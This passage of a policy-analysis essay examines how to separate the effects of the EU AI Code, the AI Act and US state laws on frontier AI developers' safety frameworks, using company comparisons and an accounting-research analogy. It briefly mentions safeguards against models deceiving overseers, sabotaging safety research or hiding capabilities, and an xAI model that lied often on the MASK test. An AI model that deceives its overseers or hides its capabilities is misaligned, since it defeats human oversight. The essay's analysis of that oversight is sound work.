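All three rules share the duties that matter most, so we can't separate the rules' effects on those duties by comparing one duty with another. We may be able to separate them by comparing companies, because the rules don't all apply to the same companies, and neither do the enforcement dates still to come.

### Who each rule covers

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Most of them don't make frontier models, and the safety chapter matters only to those that do. The table shows how the rules apply to the leading developers.

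| Company | Code of Practice | AI Act | SB 53's duties for large developers | Published framework by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed in full | Applies | Apply | Yes |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Applies | Probably apply | Yes |
| Meta | Declined to sign | Applies | Apply | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed in full | Applies | Do not apply in 2026, on reported revenue | No |
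| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Did not sign | Applies if they offer models in the EU | Unclear | No |

Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act still applies to it. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). According to METR, a company outside the Code has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act.

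SB 53's heavier duties apply to a company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. METR includes xAI among the developers covered by the law, but Stanford Law School's list of five does not. Mistral's 2025 revenue was about $200 million, according to a Forbes figure repeated in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral AI Reportedly Valued at $14B After $200M in 2025 Revenue*. That figure comes from a single source, but Mistral's actual revenue would have to be about two and a half times as high to reach the threshold. Alibaba's revenue is well above the threshold, but Chinese companies, like American ones, rarely publish how much computing they use, and it isn't clear how far California could enforce its law against Chinese companies.

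Every leading American developer is subject to the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers will offer their models in California, New York and Illinois as well as everywhere else, so the three states have in effect set a national standard. A researcher therefore can't compare a Californian developer with a Texan one, as one might compare factories in two states when only one state regulates them.

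### Meta without a signature and xAI with one

The AI Act and SB 53 apply to Meta as well as to the full signatories, so comparing Meta with them could isolate only the effect of signing beyond that of the laws. The usual method is to subtract Meta's change from the average change at the full signatories, which cancels out anything that affects both equally. The table gives the changes in AI Safety Index scores.

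| Companies | July to December 2025 | December 2025 to July 2026 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI (average) | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| xAI | −0.06 | −0.52 | −0.58 |
| Meta | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai (average) | +0.58 | −0.40 | +0.18 |

In the half-year when the final Code appeared, the three full signatories gained 0.15 points relative to Meta. About half of that gain could be the credit the index gives for signing. In the next half-year, they lost 0.26 points relative to Meta. Relative to DeepSeek and Z.ai, they instead lost 0.39 points and then gained 0.36. The signatories' own scores barely moved in the second half-year, and most of the swing comes from the companies that didn't sign.

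Meta scored higher in July 2026 partly because it answered the survey for the first time, but its framework had also grown. Zhu counted 81 material changes in the 2026 revision, 57 of them new commitments, the most of any revision in the archive. Eleven of the changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Meta's refusal to sign the Code may have given it a reason to write more, since it has to persuade the AI Office that it complies with the Act without relying on the Code. If so, the Act improved Meta's framework, and a comparison that treats Meta as untouched by EU rules would understate their effect.

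xAI's fall doesn't show that signing is harmful, because xAI had also stopped answering the survey. But its conduct gives little sign that the safety chapter constrained it. In August 2025, weeks after the EU's duties began, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that it released a coding model a week later that had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model made for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent.

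xAI revised its framework again in June 2026, probably too late for that summer's graders. Of the 44 material changes Zhu found, 24 weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Zhu found no published account of this revision, or of any earlier one by xAI. That may breach SB 53's duty to justify material changes, if METR is right that the law covers xAI.

### Mistral under the EU's rules alone

Mistral signed the Code and falls below California's revenue threshold, so its conduct could show the effect of the EU's rules without SB 53's heavier duties. It came last in the July 2026 index, and the Future of Life Institute urged it to publish a framework. One might conclude that the EU's rules achieve little and that other companies have frameworks because of American law.

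The Code doesn't always require publication, so Mistral could have a framework that outsiders haven't seen. It also might not need one, if none of its models reaches the level at which the safety chapter applies. The index graded Mistral for the first time that July, so there is no earlier score to compare it with.

Mistral was also unusual before any of the rules applied. It had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. A company with those views might have published nothing under SB 53 either, or only the minimum.

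The AI Office could settle part of this by checking whether it has a framework from Mistral and when Mistral wrote it. A document dated September 2025, with no earlier drafts, would be good evidence that the EU influenced a company that California's heavier duties didn't cover.

Mistral may not stay below SB 53's revenue threshold for long. Its annualised revenue was more than $400 million in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, and its chief executive is aiming for $80 million a month by December. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $33 million in February to that target, the total for 2026 would be about $650 million. SB 53's heavier duties would then apply to Mistral from 1 January 2027, if it has also begun training a large enough model.

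Mistral would then go from being covered only by the EU's rules to being covered by state law as well, on a known date and with its signature unchanged. If it published its first framework that January, state law would be a likely reason. But New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on the same day, so the change would show the combined effect of California's and New York's laws.

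### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

The Chinese companies seem the natural comparison group for estimating the combined effect of all the rules, because they are outside the Code and possibly outside the state laws. If their safety practices had improved as much as other companies' did, the rules would probably not be the cause of the improvement.

In practice, the three companies make a poor comparison. They work under Chinese regulation, which has its own effects, so they can't show what OpenAI would have done without the rules. The Future of Life Institute thinks their grades largely reflect that regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. DeepSeek's unstable scores weaken the comparison further.

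The rules might also influence companies they don't cover. DeepSeek or Alibaba may want European customers, or may copy a competitor's safeguards. If the Code led to improvements at these Chinese companies, it would look less effective than it was, because the researcher would subtract those improvements from the signatories' improvements.

Companies chose whether to sign the Code, which complicates all these comparisons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already held the top three places in the edition that graders finished the day before the Code came out. Companies that are careful, or that expect to find the Code easy to follow, are more likely to sign it. Signatories may therefore score higher because of the kind of companies they are, rather than because they signed. Comparing changes in scores instead of levels removes fixed differences between companies, but not differences in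 how fast they would have improved anyway.

### Remedies for overlapping policies

One remedy that Griffin and colleagues suggest, based on their simulations of overlapping policies, is to work out the time between every pair of policies before estimating anything. Precise estimates required gaps of at least three to four years with their better model, and six to seven with the model that gives each state its own baseline. The AI rules are much closer together. Only 29 months separate the start of the EU's duties in August 2025 from Illinois's first audits in January 2028, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act in between. The check is still worthwhile because it shows which pairs of rules a researcher should treat as one.

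Including every rule in the model remains necessary with a handful of companies, but each added rule leaves less data for estimating the others.

Adding places that have only one of the policies is more promising, but they must be in addition to the places already in the study. When Griffin and colleagues instead removed one law from some of the states that had both, precision fell slightly, because fewer states were then informative about each law. In AI, Mistral is the only clear candidate for such an addition, and one unusual company can't provide as much information as ten states.

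It would also help if some companies came under the rules in a different order. A company that grew large in America before entering the European market would become subject to SB 53 first and the EU's rules second. Until such a company appears, researchers can probably estimate only large effects with reasonable accuracy. In simulations with a fixed order, estimates were off by as much as 25 to 30 per cent when the true effect was small, but by only about 5 per cent when it was large.

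Griffin and colleagues also suggest studying whether finer data, such as counties instead of states, would improve the estimates. The equivalent here is to follow individual commitments or model releases instead of whole companies. Zhu's archive traces 710 commitments, but they aren't 710 independent cases, because a company revises many of them at once for the same reasons. Zhu's main statistical test therefore treats the eight revisions as the units, not the changes within them. Finer data can show what a company changed and when, but it doesn't add companies that faced different rules.

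### How accounting researchers separated a rule from its enforcement

Researchers have sometimes separated the effects of policies that arrived together. In 2005 companies listed in the EU had to start using International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Many studies found that financial markets worked better afterwards, and the standards seemed the natural explanation.

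But much else had changed. A timeline in a presentation by Leuz (2015) shows that five EU directives on financial markets, covering subjects such as market abuse and takeovers, fell in roughly the same years. Several countries also strengthened enforcement of financial reporting when they introduced the standards.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to find which of these changes was responsible. They measured liquidity, or how cheaply investors can trade a share, partly from the gap between buying and selling prices. They also asked securities regulators, accountants at PricewaterhouseCoopers and academics in 56 countries whether and when enforcement had changed between 2001 and 2009.

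The gains were limited to five countries that had tightened enforcement at the same time: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. (Norway isn't in the EU but follows its market rules.) Liquidity there rose by 18 to 23 per cent. Elsewhere in the EU there was little benefit, even in countries with strong legal systems, so good institutions alone didn't explain the pattern.

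Several kinds of variation made this possible:

- Countries combined the changes differently. Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey adopted the standards first and changed enforcement later. Japan changed enforcement in 2005 without having adopted the standards, and its liquidity rose too.
- Some companies had already used the standards voluntarily. For them the accounting hardly changed in 2005, but the enforcement did in some countries. Their liquidity rose only in the countries that had tightened enforcement.
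- Companies' financial years end in different months, so they first reported under the standards in different quarters. The researchers could then allow for anything that affected a whole country in a given quarter, including the other directives.

Even with all this, Christensen and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effects of standards and enforcement, because the two changed together in the five countries. They note that no data exist to test whether the changes reinforced each other. Such a test would need cases with both changes, either one alone, and neither, with governments assigning these combinations independently of everything else. They conclude that the standards were unlikely to be an important cause, but they don't claim to have measured the effect of enforcement, since other changes to financial reporting may have accompanied it.

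Barth and Israeli (2013), however, in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, thought the evidence pointed to both the standards and the enforcement. The question was still open enough for Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, to test whether companies with less liquid shares had benefited more.

The AI rules allow some of these comparisons on a much smaller scale. Companies that had frameworks before 2025 resemble the voluntary adopters, because requiring a framework changed little for them. The EU introduced its duties a year before it could punish a breach, much as Sweden did with accounting. But the accounting researchers could compare dozens of countries and use prices that change throughout the day. Leuz warned that overlapping changes are hardest to separate when the outcome moves slowly or is seldom observed, and researchers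 get a new AI Safety Index just twice a year.

### The months when only California could impose a fine

From 1 January to 1 August 2026, California's attorney general could seek penalties under SB 53 against a company that broke its own safety framework, while the EU's AI Office could only talk to companies. A public penalty in those seven months could have shown how companies respond to SB 53's enforcement when there is no threat of an EU fine.

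The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early opportunity. The Midas Project complained in February that OpenAI had launched this coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that those safeguards didn't apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company based this on tests and the judgement of its internal safety advisers, Nolan reports, but conceded that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxy measures.

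The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for working independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The critics have the stronger argument on timing, because SB 53 lets a company amend its framework, and OpenAI instead explained its reading in the safety report for the model in question. A court would have to decide whether that was a breach. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it had announced no case under SB 53 by early December.

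Google had a similar dispute the same month. On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety tests when performance rises materially. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the old tests still applied, then added that Google had run further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects the Deep Think update had already been running on that model.

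The two disputes make it hard to argue that the prospect of a California fine was enough to make companies follow their frameworks strictly. A fine of $1 million is tiny compared with OpenAI's value, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. But the disputes don't show that SB 53 had no effect, since outsiders don't know which launches went better because of it.

### Three dates as tests

Three dates could still separate effects that the rules of 2025 left tangled.

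| Date | What begins | What it could isolate | What to record beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU power to punish breaches | The threat of punishment, with the duties unchanged | Frameworks and model reports already with the AI Office |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act; first part of Illinois's law | The joint effect of two more state laws | Frameworks as of December 2026; how long companies took to report incidents |
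| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework duty and yearly audits | Outside checking of frameworks that companies already have | Trial audits of conduct before 2028 |

The EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, a year after its duties first applied, so a change in the following months could be due to enforcement alone. The AI Office is best placed to look for such a change because it receives each updated framework under the Code within five business days, with a changelog. It should therefore have dated copies from before August.

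The change in August was less abrupt than it looks. The European Commission wrote in earlier guidance that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the AI Office would continue its compliance talks with companies. A provider that had been taking those talks seriously may have noticed little difference.

The AI Office then used its new powers when companies had other reasons to be careful. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that the office's first requests for information came only weeks after widely publicised security incidents at several laboratories, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the two in its headline. A company that tightened its test environments that autumn may have done so more from fear of another incident than from fear of the regulator.

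Comparing companies that received a request with those that didn't won't solve this. The Commission didn't name the recipients. It also sent no request to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, which reports an interview with Virkkunen. Companies without a request may therefore have been under as much scrutiny as those with one.

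Models had also become much more capable. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026 and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. A developer that delayed a launch or added protection against hacking that summer could have been responding to its own tests or to the US government.

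A better outcome to watch is one that hacking and federal orders don't affect, such as whether OpenAI adds the missing risk levels for manipulation to its framework for regulators. If the next version includes them, EU enforcement will be a good explanation, though new research on manipulation could also explain the change.

New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on the same day in January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. From January, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement with Illinois before running a frontier model there, and whistleblower protections will begin. Both states require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

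Researchers can't attribute faster incident reports to California or New York alone, because the two states' deadlines are identical and start together. They may also have few reports to study, since New York uses California's narrow definition of an incident.

Frameworks are more promising because New York requires more detail than California, and Illinois's framework duty doesn't begin until 2028. If, around January, companies add exactly the details New York requires, its law is the likely reason. Companies may already have begun adding them, so a copy of each framework from before New York opened its registration portal in November 2026 would be more useful than one from New Year's Eve.

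Somebody has to keep copies of the framework files, because companies don't always do so. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with different text but kept the same address or version label. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, leaving only a changelog that outsiders can't check against the originals. Zhu's public archive stores each file with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. The archive could serve as the baseline for every date in the table.

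Illinois's audits, which begin in **January 2028**, are the closest parallel to the accounting study. California and New York will already require frameworks by then, so the main change will be that an outsider checks whether companies follow them. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company. According to METR, the auditor must report any material departure from the law's framework requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

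There will be no earlier audits to compare the first reports with. If auditors find twelve departures in 2028 and five in 2029, companies may have improved in response to the audits, but nobody will know how many an auditor would have found in 2026. One or two companies could provide a baseline by commissioning a trial audit now, using the method they expect to use in 2028. Anthropic may be the easiest to persuade, since its framework already commits it to outside audits. For the same reason, it would be the least typical, and the law would probably change its behavior less than other companies'.

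Researchers should also track the content of frameworks before the audits begin. A company can prepare for an audit by following its framework more closely or by promising less, and researchers can tell which only by comparing the framework with its older text. Gallagher expects Anthropic's compliance framework to pass easily because she thinks Anthropic designed it to, in which case a clean report would be weak evidence of safety.

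California may spoil this test. Governor Newsom's November 2026 recommendations include independent testing throughout a model's training and use. He had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. If legislators turn the recommendations into law on SB 53's timetable, with a signature in September 2027, the new duties will take effect on 1 January 2028, the same day as Illinois's audits. If California's duties started even a year later, researchers could observe the audits first.
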